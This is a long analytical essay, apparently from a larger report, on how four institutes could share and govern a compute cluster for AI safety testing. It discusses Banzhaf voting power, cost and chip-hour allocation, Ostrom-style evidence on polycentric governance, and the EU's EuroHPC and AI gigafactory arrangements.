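The Banzhaf index gives a coalition of members A and D the same weight as one of A and B, even if A and D have never agreed. Max Albert argued in 2003 that such an index can't explain or predict real votes, and that not knowing how members will vote is no reason to treat every outcome as equally likely.

Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, reply that the index is mainly for designing rules. When the European Union gave France and Italy equal votes, it equalized the part of their influence that comes from the rule. It couldn't make them equally influential overall and wasn't trying to. Felsenthal and Machover also defend equal likelihood as the sensible assumption when nothing is known about the voters. Among 20 voters, there are 184,756 ways to split ten against ten and only one way for all of them to vote yes, so an even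 split is a much better guess. This argument is persuasive for a founding agreement that has to outlast several governments, but less so if everyone already knows who the allies are.

If C and D always vote together, they act as one member with 25 votes. At a threshold of 51, any two of A, B and the pair can then win, so A's power drops from 50 percent to a third. If A and B always oppose each other, nothing passes at a threshold of 75, although the index gives each of them half of the power. Some versions of the index, such as the Banzhaf-Owen value, account for known alliances. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) discusses several of them and notes that no single index suits every case. The institutes could calculate their power once with all coalitions equally likely and again with the alliances they expect, then avoid any rule that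 gives alarming results in either case.

The evidence on the standard index is mixed, partly because researchers have tested different uses of it. If people voted at random, the chance that one vote decides an election would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) used American and European election data and found that the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the number itself, because large elections are close less often than random voting implies. This is a good reason not to use the index to set countries' votes by population, but it has little bearing on a board with four members. In *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, an experiment on bargaining in supervised chat rooms, two standard indices matched the power that blocks of votes gave their holders, and simple proportions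 did not. The experimenters had removed most other political influences, so the result supports the index as a measure of the voting rule itself, not of politics as a whole.

The index can also hide a veto, as it does at the IMF, where major decisions need 85 percent of the votes. At that threshold, the index gives the United States 2.90 percent of the power, the same as Japan, China and Germany. But the United States is the only member with more than 15 percent of the votes, so only it can block a decision that every other member supports. The index doesn't show this difference because random coalitions that reach 85 percent usually only just reach it, so losing any large member would defeat them. The institutes should therefore check for vetoes separately. A has a veto at thresholds of 60 and above, and B gets one at 75.

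### Who should pay, and in what form?

The voting calculations took the cost shares as given, but the institutes could divide the cost differently. If the cluster costs 80 a year, as in the earlier example, an equal split would charge each institute 20. This is easy to understand, but D now pays 8 and might not be able to afford 20.

A scale based on national income charges more to members who can pay more, and it makes the bills predictable. The IMF sets each country's financial commitment by a quota, guided by a formula that gives half its weight to the size of the economy and the rest to openness to trade, economic variability and reserves. The quota also largely determines a country's votes and how much it can normally borrow, so a single negotiation affects all three, which has made the quotas hard to update. Petróczy reports that voting shares still differ substantially from what the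 economic figures would imply, and a change needs 85 percent of the votes. The four institutes could avoid this difficulty by adjusting their shares automatically, perhaps every three years, using published income figures.

Under an income scale, however, an institute pays nothing extra to run another job. Charging for use corrects this. In the earlier example, an institute wouldn't launch a test run worth 10 to it if it were charged 15 for delaying the others. Buchanan and Tullock point out that such charges can replace stricter voting rules. If A has to pay for the delays it causes, D has less need for a veto over the queue. But charges also discourage useful tests, especially at institutes with little money.

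The institutes could combine the two. If 60 of the 80 pays for the machine and its staff and 20 for electricity and repairs, they could divide the 60 by income and the 20 by use. D would pay 6 plus its share of the running costs, for a total of 10 in a year when it ran 20 percent of the jobs and 7 in a year when it ran 5 percent. Votes should depend only on the fixed part, because otherwise an institute could gain votes by running more jobs.

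Some members may prefer to pay in kind, with chips, electricity or engineers. This can bring in things the board couldn't easily buy, and a government may find it easier to lend staff than to send money abroad. But it is hard to agree on what the contribution is worth. If A values its server hall at 10 a year but the board could rent similar space for 6, A should get credit for 6. Similarly, if B supplies old chips that run at half speed, each hour on them should count as half an hour. The board should also avoid depending on a part that only one member can maintain, a problem CERN had with its Russian-built detector parts.

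### Dividing a million chip-hours

Suppose the cluster provides 1,000,000 chip-hours a year. The four institutes could split 20 percent of them equally and 60 percent in proportion to what each pays, and award the last 20 percent by open competition. A member that pays a fraction *s* of the cost would be guaranteed 50,000 + 600,000*s* hours.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cost | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 100% |
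| Equal part | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Part by contribution | 270,000 | 180,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| Guaranteed hours | 320,000 | 230,000 | 140,000 | 110,000 | 800,000 |
| Open competition | | | | | 200,000 |

D now knows that its 10 percent buys 110,000 guaranteed hours. It pays 8 for them, which works out to 13,750 hours for each unit of money, while A gets about 8,900. Members that pay less than a quarter of the cost get more than their proportional share of the guaranteed hours, and those that pay more get less. Some hours are divided equally because even a small institute needs a minimum number to run a serious test. A larger equal part would help D more, but it would also give A a stronger reason to buy its own machine.

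A can make up the difference in the competition, where it would need to win 130,000 of the 200,000 hours to reach 45 percent of the total. Its rivals would include the other three institutes and outside researchers, such as the university team from the earlier example. If the board chose the winners by a weighted vote with a threshold of 51, A would need only one ally each time, and the allies could take turns. Reviewers from outside the four institutes would be fairer and could judge the proposals without knowing who wrote them.

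Chip-hours can't be saved for later, so an institute that won't use its hours should have to release them to the others, say a month in advance, and should get some credit for doing so. Otherwise it has good reason to hold on to them in case it needs them.

### Free-riders and the largest payer

Some of the programme's work benefits every institute, including those that don't pay for it. Suppose spending 10 on maintaining the test software is worth 4 to each of the four institutes. Together they gain 16, but an institute that paid the whole bill would lose 6, so each would rather wait for another to pay. They can solve this by requiring everyone to contribute equally, so that each pays 2.5 and all four gain. Under their normal cost shares, A would pay 4.5 for something worth 4 to it, and at a threshold of 70 it could block the plan.

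Buchanan and Tullock credit the economist Knut Wicksell with the idea that proposals unable to win even a majority under the usual taxes might pass almost unanimously if the group changed who pays. When a worthwhile project keeps failing to pass, the institutes should therefore consider dividing its cost differently before they lower the voting threshold.

Another problem is that A's size gives it influence that no voting rule can take away, as the United States had in Intelsat. If A left, the other three would have to cover the full 80 between them, and each of their bills would rise by 82 percent, with B's going from 24 to almost 44. A right to leave is also valuable to small members. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses are more common where members vote by majority or with weighted votes than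 where they need unanimity. They interpret the clauses as insurance for weak states against later decisions that harm them.

The clause that protects D would also let A threaten the others. One solution is to make the notice period depend on the size of the contribution, so that D could leave after six months but A would have to keep paying for two years. The others would then have time to find a new partner or move to a smaller machine. A might accept this in return for the budget veto that a threshold of 70 gives it.

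### Which rule for which decision?

International organisations commonly use several voting rules at once. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey that relies partly on conversations with language models, finds that the strictest rules usually apply to money, security and changes to the founding agreement. Of the organisations it covers, ITER, a joint project to develop fusion power, is the closest parallel to the cluster. The European Union has about 45 percent of the votes in ITER and no other member has more than about 10 percent, but the budget, changes to the cost shares and the admission of new members all require unanimity. The Council of the European Union makes many decisions by a double majority, normally 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the EU's population.

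None of these rules takes account of how much a member cares about a decision. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, argue that quadratic voting could in theory correct this. Members buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number they want, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. A member can then outvote others on an issue that matters greatly to it, but only at a steep price. Posner and Sykes concede that the idea may be too unusual for organisations to adopt soon, and the four institutes could do most of what they need with ordinary rules:

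| Decision | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a job or locking an account after a suspected leak | Any one institute, for 72 hours; three must agree to extend it | A short mistaken pause does little harm, and a delay could do a lot |
| Ordering the queue and making routine purchases | 51 weighted votes | The operator carries out the decision, and the board can soon reverse it |
| Judging whether a test method is sound | Three of the four, with one vote each | Paying more doesn't make an institute a better judge |
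| Annual budget | 70 weighted votes; last year's budget continues if the vote fails | Power roughly follows payment, and A can't shut the cluster down by refusing to agree |
| Changing the cost shares or the formula for hours, or admitting a member | 75 weighted votes from at least three institutes | A and B can't rewrite the terms by themselves |
| Suspending the vote of a member that hasn't paid | Automatic after a fixed period | Nobody has to accuse a partner |
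| Expelling a member | All of the other three | The accused has no veto, but no pair can force a rival out |
| Requiring institutes to act at home, for example by publishing incident reports | Binding only on those that vote for it | The board can't force an institute to comply |
| Selling the cluster, admitting a new reader of the private test set, or amending the founding agreement | All four | The harm could be large and hard to undo |

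## Does dispersed authority perform better than central authority?

Careful voting rules are worth the trouble only if four institutes sharing a cluster run it better than one institute would for everybody. The best evidence comes from older fields, mainly policing, natural resources and environmental policy. An ideal study would randomly assign some places to have a job done by one central authority and others to have the same job done by several independent ones. The main studies all fall short of this in different ways.

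### Small and large police forces

American national commissions used to recommend getting rid of most small police departments. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues checked whether large departments gave better service, and *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) summarises the results.

The first study took place around Indianapolis. Speedway, Beech Grove and Lawrence were independent towns of 12,000 to 16,000 people, with 18 to 25 police officers each. Next to each town was a very similar neighbourhood, also white, middle-class and full of single-family houses, served by the Indianapolis police, a force of over 1,100. The researchers asked residents about their experiences rather than using police records, because departments record crime differently and may change how they record it when they are judged by the numbers. The large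 department didn't beat the small ones on any measure. The residents it served were victims of crime more often, waited longer for the police and were less likely to rate police work as outstanding.

The towns also spent more, about $12.76 per resident against an estimated $10.72 in the city neighbourhoods, so the extra 19 percent may explain some of the difference. Higher spending can't explain the later results so easily. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, the small departments did better and cost less. In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, Ostrom and Whitaker compared the police in two poor Black villages near Chicago with those in similar parts of the city. Chicago spent about 14 times as much per resident, but its residents reported no better experiences and gave their police somewhat lower ratings.

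A 1972 study of 44 neighbourhoods around St. Louis had a less clear result. Every row of the table except the last shows the share of neighbourhoods in each group that did better than average.

| | Up to 10 officers (9 neighbourhoods) | 11 to 76 officers (24 neighbourhoods) | 436 or 2,200 officers (11 neighbourhoods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer residents were victims of crime | 78% | 42% | 45% |
| More residents called police work outstanding | 44% | 67% | 9% |
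| More residents strongly agreed that the police treat everyone equally | 78% | 46% | 45% |
| Fewer residents knew someone the police had mistreated | 44% | 46% | 63% |
| Police cost per resident | $7.20–$20.56 | $12.18–$36.87 | $19.29–$52.77 |

The large departments did best on mistreatment, and the smallest did worse than the middle group on the overall rating. The first column covers only nine neighbourhoods, so a single one moves the figure by 11 points. Whitaker and colleagues conclude in favour of small to medium-sized departments, and the figures support that conclusion better than a rule that smaller is always better.

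Matching the neighbourhoods rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that big-city police look worse because they work in poorer areas. But people who chose to live in a small independent town may like its government and so rate its police more favourably. All the city neighbourhoods in the first study also had the same police force, so one badly run department could have produced the whole result, though the studies in four other metropolitan areas make that much less likely. The researchers also checked whether small departments earned better ratings by being lenient with residents. In Grand Rapids and Nashville, small and large departments stopped residents at almost the same rate.

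However, the surveys measured neighbourhood service, not murder investigations or crime laboratories. Small departments spent a larger share of their budgets on patrols, while Indianapolis spent more on detectives and supervisors, so it isn't surprising that residents noticed the patrols. Vincent Ostrom's argument about scale would imply that a town can run its own patrols but should share a laboratory with other towns.

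A bigger problem with using these results to defend polycentric governance is that comparing small police departments with large ones mostly tests size, because a town with its own small department still has one police authority. To test dispersal, researchers have to compare metropolitan areas that have many departments with areas that have few. Ostrom and Parks tried this in 1973, using a 1966 survey that covered 2,000 residents of 109 cities, according to Shareable's *What Nobel Laureate Elinor Ostrom’s early work tells us about defunding the police*. Theirs is the most direct test in the police research, but its results are the least clear. The results went against merging departments when they counted departments per 100,000 inhabitants, but gave some support for mergers, mainly as a way to save money, when they used the total number of departments.

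The small departments' success has also been hard to copy. *The Relevance of the Municipality Debate for the Solution of Collective Action Problems*, a working paper from the F. A. Hayek Program, reports that later research found community policing generally ineffective when governments introduced it widely. The paper attributes this to a poor fit with other public safety organisations and bad incentives from federal policy. A big department can adopt a small one's methods without giving residents any more control over the department.

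### What keeps a commons going?

Research on Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles covers many more places. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies and scored how well each supported the principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from theoretical argument rather than fieldwork.

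They also took 77 cases from the more detailed studies. They split three of the principles in two, which made eleven, and recorded whether each one was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. Many cases lacked information on some principles, so the totals differ. These are the success rates for five of the eleven:

| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
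|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| What members take matches what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Penalties start small and grow | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Governance has several nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The principle of nested layers, the closest of the eleven to polycentric governance, had the weakest support. It was the only one that missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, since chance alone would produce a link this strong 6.5 percent of the time. The review gives much stronger support for monitors who answer to the users than for any particular number of layers.

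It also includes no central authorities for comparison. Every case was a community managing its own forest, fishery, pasture or water, so the figures only compare well-organised communities with badly organised ones. They refute the old claim that such communities must fail, but they don't show whether a government department would have managed the same resources better.

Even within these cases, success may lead communities to adopt the principles, rather than result from them. A village with a healthy fishery can afford to pay a monitor and has less to quarrel about. Decline can also prompt communities to adopt the principles. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 community forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition, because villagers tended to hire guards after a forest had already deteriorated.

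The choice of cases may also favour the theory. Cox and colleagues searched general databases and a special collection at Indiana University, where Ostrom worked. They accepted each author's judgement of whether a principle was present, and a researcher who admires the principles may look harder for them in a thriving village than in a failing one. They also excluded cases with ambiguously described outcomes from the success counts, which removes middling cases and can sharpen the contrast. Reassuringly, the 31 studies that never mentioned the principles supported them slightly more strongly than the 60 designed to evaluate them (3.97 against 3.60), although that gap could easily be chance.

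The principles seem to work together. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) recoded 69 of the same cases with a stricter definition of success, which required that the resource not be deteriorating and that its users have no problems with conflict or trust. The 39 successes had an average of 8.7 of the eleven principles, and the 30 failures had 4.3. Every case with ten or eleven principles succeeded. Rules that fit local conditions and a fair match between what users contribute and what they take best distinguished successes from failures, and graduated penalties further improved the odds of success.

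Part of this link may come from the definitions. If success requires an absence of conflict, a community with a good way of settling disputes is more likely to count as successful, regardless of what happens to its fish. Only 27 cases had information on every principle, so Baggio and colleagues repeated the analysis twice, first treating principles with missing information as absent and then as present. The specific combinations of principles linked to success became less reliable, but the general advantage of having many principles remained.

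The four institutes' guaranteed hours already rise with what they pay, but their rules contain no mild penalties for misuse. If B keeps mislabeling jobs as urgent, a week at the back of the queue would be a sensible first penalty.

### Do more centres make better decisions?

Newig and Fritsch (2009), in *Environmental governance*, come closer to comparing dispersed and central authority. They analysed 47 published case studies of environmental decisions in North America and Western Europe and found that highly polycentric systems, with many agencies and levels of government, produced decisions with higher environmental standards than more centralised systems did.

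This result is about outputs, meaning what the decision-makers agreed to do, such as setting a strict limit on river pollution. The outcome, a cleaner river, depends on whether anyone enforces the limit. The study found no link between the scale at which people made decisions and how effective governance was. What the participants already wanted had the strongest influence on the results. A region full of committed environmentalists might both create many agencies and pass strict rules, even if the agencies didn't make the rules any stricter. The evidence is tentative, and Newig and Fritsch called their analysis a "plausibility probe".

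Wider participation does not reliably produce stricter environmental rules. In *More Effective Natural Resource Management Through Participatory Governance*, Newig (2009) reviewed the comparative research, almost all of it American, and called the evidence "sporadic and ambiguous." One study in the review, by Layzer, found that collaborative protection of ecosystems gave weaker results than ordinary regulation because some participants wanted to develop the resource. Newig expects the effect to depend on who takes part. If officials care more about the environment than local people do, giving local people a say may weaken the rules.

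An AI safety body would have the same difficulty with companies. They know things about their models that nobody else does, so a standard written without them could be badly designed. Including them as a fifth participant could make the standard technically better but also less strict, because they have products to sell.

Newig wanted more experiments and stricter comparisons. A later meta-analysis, *Does stakeholder participation improve environmental governance?*, covers 305 cases, a much larger sample, but its subject is participation, which a central agency can also offer.

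### Unequal power

In *Polycentric Systems of Governance* (2019), Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby proposed conditions under which a polycentric system should deliver the advantages its supporters expect. The centres should operate at different levels, have authority that matches the reach of the problem, and use a variety of rules and institutions. They also need some general rules that apply to all of them, links for learning from one another, and ways to hold each centre accountable and settle disputes. Carlisle and Gruby drew these conditions from earlier theory and research, so they are hypotheses to test. The four institutes could meet most of them, but their authority doesn't match the reach of the problem because it doesn't extend to the companies.

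A system could formally satisfy the whole list while one member decided everything that mattered. Morrison, Adger and colleagues (2019) argue in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* that researchers have neglected this problem. They distinguish power that comes from formal rules, power that comes from carrying out the rules, and power over how people describe a problem. Institute A could have all three. Its 45 votes give it the first. If its staff ran the machine, they could decide which job had to wait for maintenance. If it also wrote the first draft of every joint report, it would strongly influence what the other members regarded as dangerous.

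In environmental policy, powerful groups have sometimes weakened or bypassed rules under dispersed authority. The European Union's Water Framework Directive commits member states to good water quality, but in some river basins local officials with ties to farming used their discretion to weaken the standards. Under REDD+, a United Nations scheme that rewards developing countries for protecting forests, governments, local elites and foreign carbon traders bypassed safeguards for Indigenous communities and captured much of the benefit. Such abuses can be harder to see when many organisations are involved, because each is responsible for only a small part.

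Morrison and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their argument, so the examples don't show how often polycentric systems go wrong or whether central ones go wrong less often. Power can also be abused under central authority, since whoever captures that authority controls the whole system. Morrison and colleagues accept that all governance involves unequal power and add that power can be useful. A strong government can steer many smaller bodies towards a common goal, and campaign groups or cities can form coalitions that make cheating more visible. The United States used its power both to help create Intelsat and, later, to expose it to competition.

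This counters the suggestion that power is a problem specific to dispersed systems. But studies that only count the centres are still flawed, because two systems with the same number of centres and identical voting rules could divide power very differently.

### How far do the results carry to AI?

*Polycentric Governance of Data Ecosystems* (Kernstock, Stahl and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest industrial evidence. It studies three arrangements for sharing data between organisations in the car, mobility and manufacturing industries. Powerful established companies govern these arrangements jointly, with no single company in charge. They control who may join, share accountability and recognise data providers' contributions, and these practices change as an arrangement starts, stabilises and grows.

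The study is good evidence that strong companies with competing interests can make common rules, but weak evidence that those rules work better than the rules of a platform with one owner. It covers only three arrangements that still exist, so it can't show how many others collapsed. Also, a manufacturer that shares data expects useful data in return, while an AI company that submits to a joint safety test may have to delay its most profitable product, which gives it much less reason to keep cooperating.

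AI also differs from a fishery in how many parties hold the resource. Dozens of boats may fish the same bay, but Garrido-Merchán points out that only a handful of firms and states have the computing clusters that frontier models require. Farmers who share a canal have a strong reason to look after it because they suffer when it fails, whereas a company that releases a dangerous model bears only part of the harm. Most of the people who might suffer have no say in the company's decisions.

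Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* makes a useful distinction between making AI and using it. Medical boards, insurers and public buyers are already dispersed and know their own fields. A medical board could refuse to certify a practice that relies on an unsafe tool, and a public buyer could refuse to pay for such a tool. The essay argues that many such bodies together can force AI companies to meet demands they didn't set. But it accepts that these bodies can't undo the concentration among companies that build frontier models, however many of them act. It assigns the security of model weights and the limits on dangerous abilities to states, acting alone or together.

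That division seems right, though expert bodies have their own interests. A commenter on the essay said that taxi drivers might call self-driving cars unsafe when they are really worried about their jobs. Fishers usually want to keep fishing, so they have a reason to set sensible limits, but professionals who expect AI to replace them might prefer to allow no AI at all.

Speed is another difference. Farmers near Valencia, Spain, take water disputes to a tribunal that has met every Thursday for at least five centuries, so it has had a long time to correct mistakes. The internet registries' review of their rules took more than two and a half years to produce a recommended text, and several generations of frontier models came out in that time. Central authority isn't necessarily faster, because governments first have to agree to create it. Cosmos Institute recounts that Elinor Ostrom made this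 point about climate change late in her career, when she wanted cities, regions and countries to try different measures at once instead of waiting for a global treaty, so that more people could learn what worked.

The most serious difference between village forests and AI infrastructure is how far a failure can spread. When a village ruins its forest, the next village still has one, and researchers can learn from both. Some AI failures might harm everyone. Whether dispersed authority helps in those cases depends on whether one authority's success is enough to prevent the harm or one authority's failure is enough to cause it.

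Suppose each of the four institutes tests the same model and has a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10 for a single central institute of the same quality. But if four companies each have a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of letting it escape during the year, the chance that at least one escapes is about 34 percent. With *n* independent centres that each fail with probability *p*, the risk falls to *p*<sup>*n*</sup> if one success is enough to prevent harm and rises to 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> if one failure is enough to cause it.

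This is a good reason to have several testers and few holders of dangerous weights. But more testers also raise more false alarms. If each of four institutes has a 10 percent chance of wrongly failing a safe model, at least one will do so 34 percent of the time, so they would need a quick way to check an alarm before it caused a long delay.

The calculation for the testers also assumes that their mistakes are independent, which shared infrastructure makes less likely. If all four use the same software and the same questions, one flaw can mislead them all. Suppose a common flaw accounts for half of each institute's 10 percent miss rate. All four then miss the danger about 5 percent of the time, 500 times as often as if their mistakes were independent. If D, the smallest, developed its own tests and shared none of the others' flaws, the figure would fall tenfold, to about 0.5 percent, although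 D's separate tests would look like wasteful duplication in the budget.

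## How are countries pooling computing power and models for AI?

Having four institutes test the same model separately may be worth the extra cost because they can make different mistakes, but four separate computers are harder to justify. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so four countries with a quarter of the chips each may be unable to train a model they could have trained together. European governments have bought supercomputers jointly since 2018 through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), the main working example of states pooling compute.

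### Who belongs to EuroHPC

The regulation that has governed EuroHPC since 2021 lists three kinds of members: the European Union, represented by the European Commission; participating states; and private members. The participating states are all 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway, along with other countries that join the EU's research or digital programmes. The private members were initially two industry associations. Their chairs may speak at governing board meetings but can't vote.

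EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* now lists Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom as members. Members from outside the EU have fewer rights. When the UK government (2024) announced its entry, it warned that British researchers couldn't apply for grants from two EU programmes that the UK doesn't pay into, and that EuroHPC restricted some projects to EU states. In return, the EU agreed to reimburse the UK when such restrictions applied to research money the UK had paid.

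Any EuroHPC member can leave with six months' notice, but it still owes its share of commitments made before it gave notice. Each state can also veto how EuroHPC spends that state's contribution on applicants from its territory. A government can therefore join without letting the other members redirect its research budget.

### Half the votes for the Commission

The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. The EU always has 50 percent of the votes, which the Commission casts as a block. The division of the other half depends on the decision:

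| Decision | How the states' half is divided | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative budget, director, admitting or removing members, access to the EU's machine time | Equally among all participating states | The EU and at least half of the states' votes |
| Which supercomputers to buy and who hosts them | Among EU countries only | The EU and 55 percent of EU countries, with 65 percent of their population |
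| Tenders for a particular machine, and its later sale | By what each state contributes to that machine | 75 percent of all votes |
| Research, training and networking programmes | Equally in a first vote, then among EU countries only | The EU and 55 percent of the states' votes, then the same majority as for buying machines |

The Commission can block any decision in the table but can't pass one alone, much like Comsat in the early years of Intelsat. The board counts absent members' votes in the total, so a state that stays away in effect votes no.

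The rule for particular machines can leave smaller contributors with no influence. Suppose three states provide 60, 25 and 15 percent of the national money for a supercomputer. They have 30, 12.5 and 7.5 percent of all votes. The Commission and the largest state together have 80 percent, which is enough to decide, but the Commission and the two smaller states have 70 percent, which is not. The largest state therefore has a veto, and the other two can never affect the result. The smaller states should settle their share of the machine's time before they pay, because they won't be able to win it in a vote later.

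The board doesn't control its own founding rules either. It can ask the Commission for a change, but the Council of the EU, where only EU governments vote, adopts the regulation. The 2021 text required the use of EuroHPC's machines to "focus on civilian applications." The Council dropped those words when it amended the regulation in January 2026, and Switzerland and Norway had no vote. CERN's ban on work for military requirements is much safer from this kind of change, because it is in a treaty among the member states themselves.

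### How EuroHPC divides machine time

EuroHPC owns its largest supercomputers outright. The EU pays up to half of the cost of buying and running each one, and the country or group of countries that hosts it pays the rest. For mid-range machines the EU's share is at most 35 percent, and EuroHPC owns them jointly with the hosts.

The EU's share of a machine's computing time matches its share of the machine's lifetime cost, and the host countries divide the remaining time among themselves. For example, if the EU pays half the cost of a machine that provides 1,000,000 hours a year, it gets 500,000 hours. If the three states above host that machine and split the other half according to what they paid, they get 300,000, 125,000 and 75,000 hours.

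The EU's hours make this a pool and not just a subsidy, because researchers from any EU country, and from many associated ones, can compete for them even if their own government paid nothing towards that machine. Independent experts normally judge the proposals. Public bodies use the hours for free, as do small companies for some of their research. Other companies pay market prices, and EuroHPC can sell them no more than 20 percent of the EU's hours, or 100,000 in this example. EuroHPC's director can also give direct access for an emergency, or for work that the EU considers essential to its security and defence.

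A country that hosts no machine still depends on winning these competitions, while a host has guaranteed hours. One rule spreads this advantage by generally making a country that hosts a high-end or mid-range machine wait at least five years before bidding for another of these kinds.

EuroHPC also has a partial answer to the problem of the master password in A's building. A national computing centre runs the machine under a hosting agreement with EuroHPC. The centre must have an audit done of how the machine's hours are used and send the board a report every year, and the EU's Court of Justice decides disputes. A host could still physically lock everyone out, but the other members would have a court that could rule against the host, which the four institutes do not have.

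Host countries still have a good deal of control over pooled machines. They keep their own computing hours and run the equipment on their own soil. They can no longer choose new machines without the Commission's consent, but they have also avoided paying half the cost.

### Nineteen factories or one system?

In 2024 the EU extended this arrangement to AI through "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres equipped for AI, with staff who help companies and researchers use them. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running the machines, according to a Council announcement that IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced. By July 2026 there were 19 AI factories and 13 smaller "antennas", which EuroHPC JU (2026) describes as offering free, customised support to small companies and start-ups.

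Critics of the programme complain that the centres don't work as one system. A start-up that has learned to use one centre wants to move its work to another without changing its software or applying again from scratch. The best evidence that this was still a problem in 2026 comes from EuroHPC itself. In April it opened a call, *Cooperation of Artificial Intelligence Factories and Factories Antennas* (2026), whose central objective was to make the centres "interoperable technically and procedurally." The call doesn't show how much time users were losing.

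In Vincent Ostrom's terms, the factories were clearly independent centres, but it was less clear how far they took account of one another. EuroHPC's rules carefully set out who owns each machine and who gets time on it. Governments had less reason to negotiate over passwords, file formats and application forms because these don't affect any country's share, though they determine how easily a researcher in Lisbon can use a machine in Finland.

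A shared booking system can send separate jobs to each of the 19 AI factories, which is very useful for testing many models or running small experiments. But even perfect coordination wouldn't let the factories work as a single computer to train one very large model, because slow links between cities would leave many of the chips idle. The Council accepted in *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) that even the most advanced factories would mainly be able to develop mid-range models.

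### The gigafactories

That regulation gave EuroHPC the power to support AI gigafactories, which must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the strongest existing AI factory. Agence Europe reports that the smaller of two gigafactory sizes requires 25,000 processors in a first phase and 75,000 in a second.

Private companies have a much larger role in AI gigafactories than in EuroHPC's supercomputers. A consortium of companies, sometimes with public partners, builds and runs each gigafactory. The EU pays up to 17 percent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more states must at least match that. If the EU and the states each pay 17 percent, together they receive 34 percent of the machine time. The consortium pays the rest of the capital cost and all the running costs.

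Governments would pay a smaller share of the whole project than of the computing equipment alone. If the equipment cost €3 billion and the site another €1 billion, governments would pay €1.02 billion, or about a quarter of the construction cost. They would pay nothing towards electricity or staff except by buying additional computing hours.

The regulation lets EuroHPC either own a share of the equipment in proportion to what the EU pays or buy guaranteed computing hours of the same value. The tender that opened in July 2026 uses the second option. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the EU and the participating governments acquire access time from the winners, which makes them closer to customers with a long contract than to co-owners.

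They are unusually powerful customers, however. Each gigafactory must have a public body on which the Commission and the states that paid for it sit. The consortium needs this body's approval before it:

- gives access to users from outside the EU who might raise security concerns
- changes its ownership or control, moves critical equipment out of the EU, or restructures its finances in a major way
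- significantly changes the purpose of the gigafactory.

Inside EuroHPC, the Commission has half the votes on matters concerning this body, and the contributing states share the rest according to what they paid. Decisions need 75 percent of the votes, as they do for supercomputers. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, the governments have the right to use the machine (withdrawal) and a veto over some decisions about who else can use it (exclusion) and about selling or leasing it (alienation), while the consortium manages it. The veto should be enough to stop a sale to a foreign company, but it gives governments no general power over which models the consortium trains in its own 66 percent of the machine's time.

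### Repeated delays

The Commission expected four or five candidates and received 77 proposals for 60 sites, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). At one point it hoped to choose the winners by the end of 2025. Instead, the tender opened on 30 July 2026, with room for up to seven projects. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the Commission hoped to combine up to €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion from private investors. Eighteen EU countries had signed the agreement to buy machine time jointly. The EU's part of the money looks like this:

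| | Medium-sized (Lot 1) | Large (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, second phase | €400 million | €800 million |
| Deadline for bids at the start | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Deadline at the start of December 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

In October, EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December after no bids had arrived, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. On 5 November it gave the medium-sized projects until February, so that governments could finish their national budget procedures. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the delay very regrettable but told ECO that the member states had asked for it. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA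 de la UE* reported a further extension for the large projects, to give bidders more time. The Commission still expected to choose winners in early 2027 and construction to start that year. The winners would have up to 18 months after signing to begin operating.

Some of the delay arises because several governments have to commit money at once. A state must promise its share before the tender if the gigafactory would be on its own territory. EuroHPC JU tells bidders that supporting one elsewhere is optional. Governments therefore have a reason to back a site at home, even if a neighbour has cheaper electricity and a better plan.

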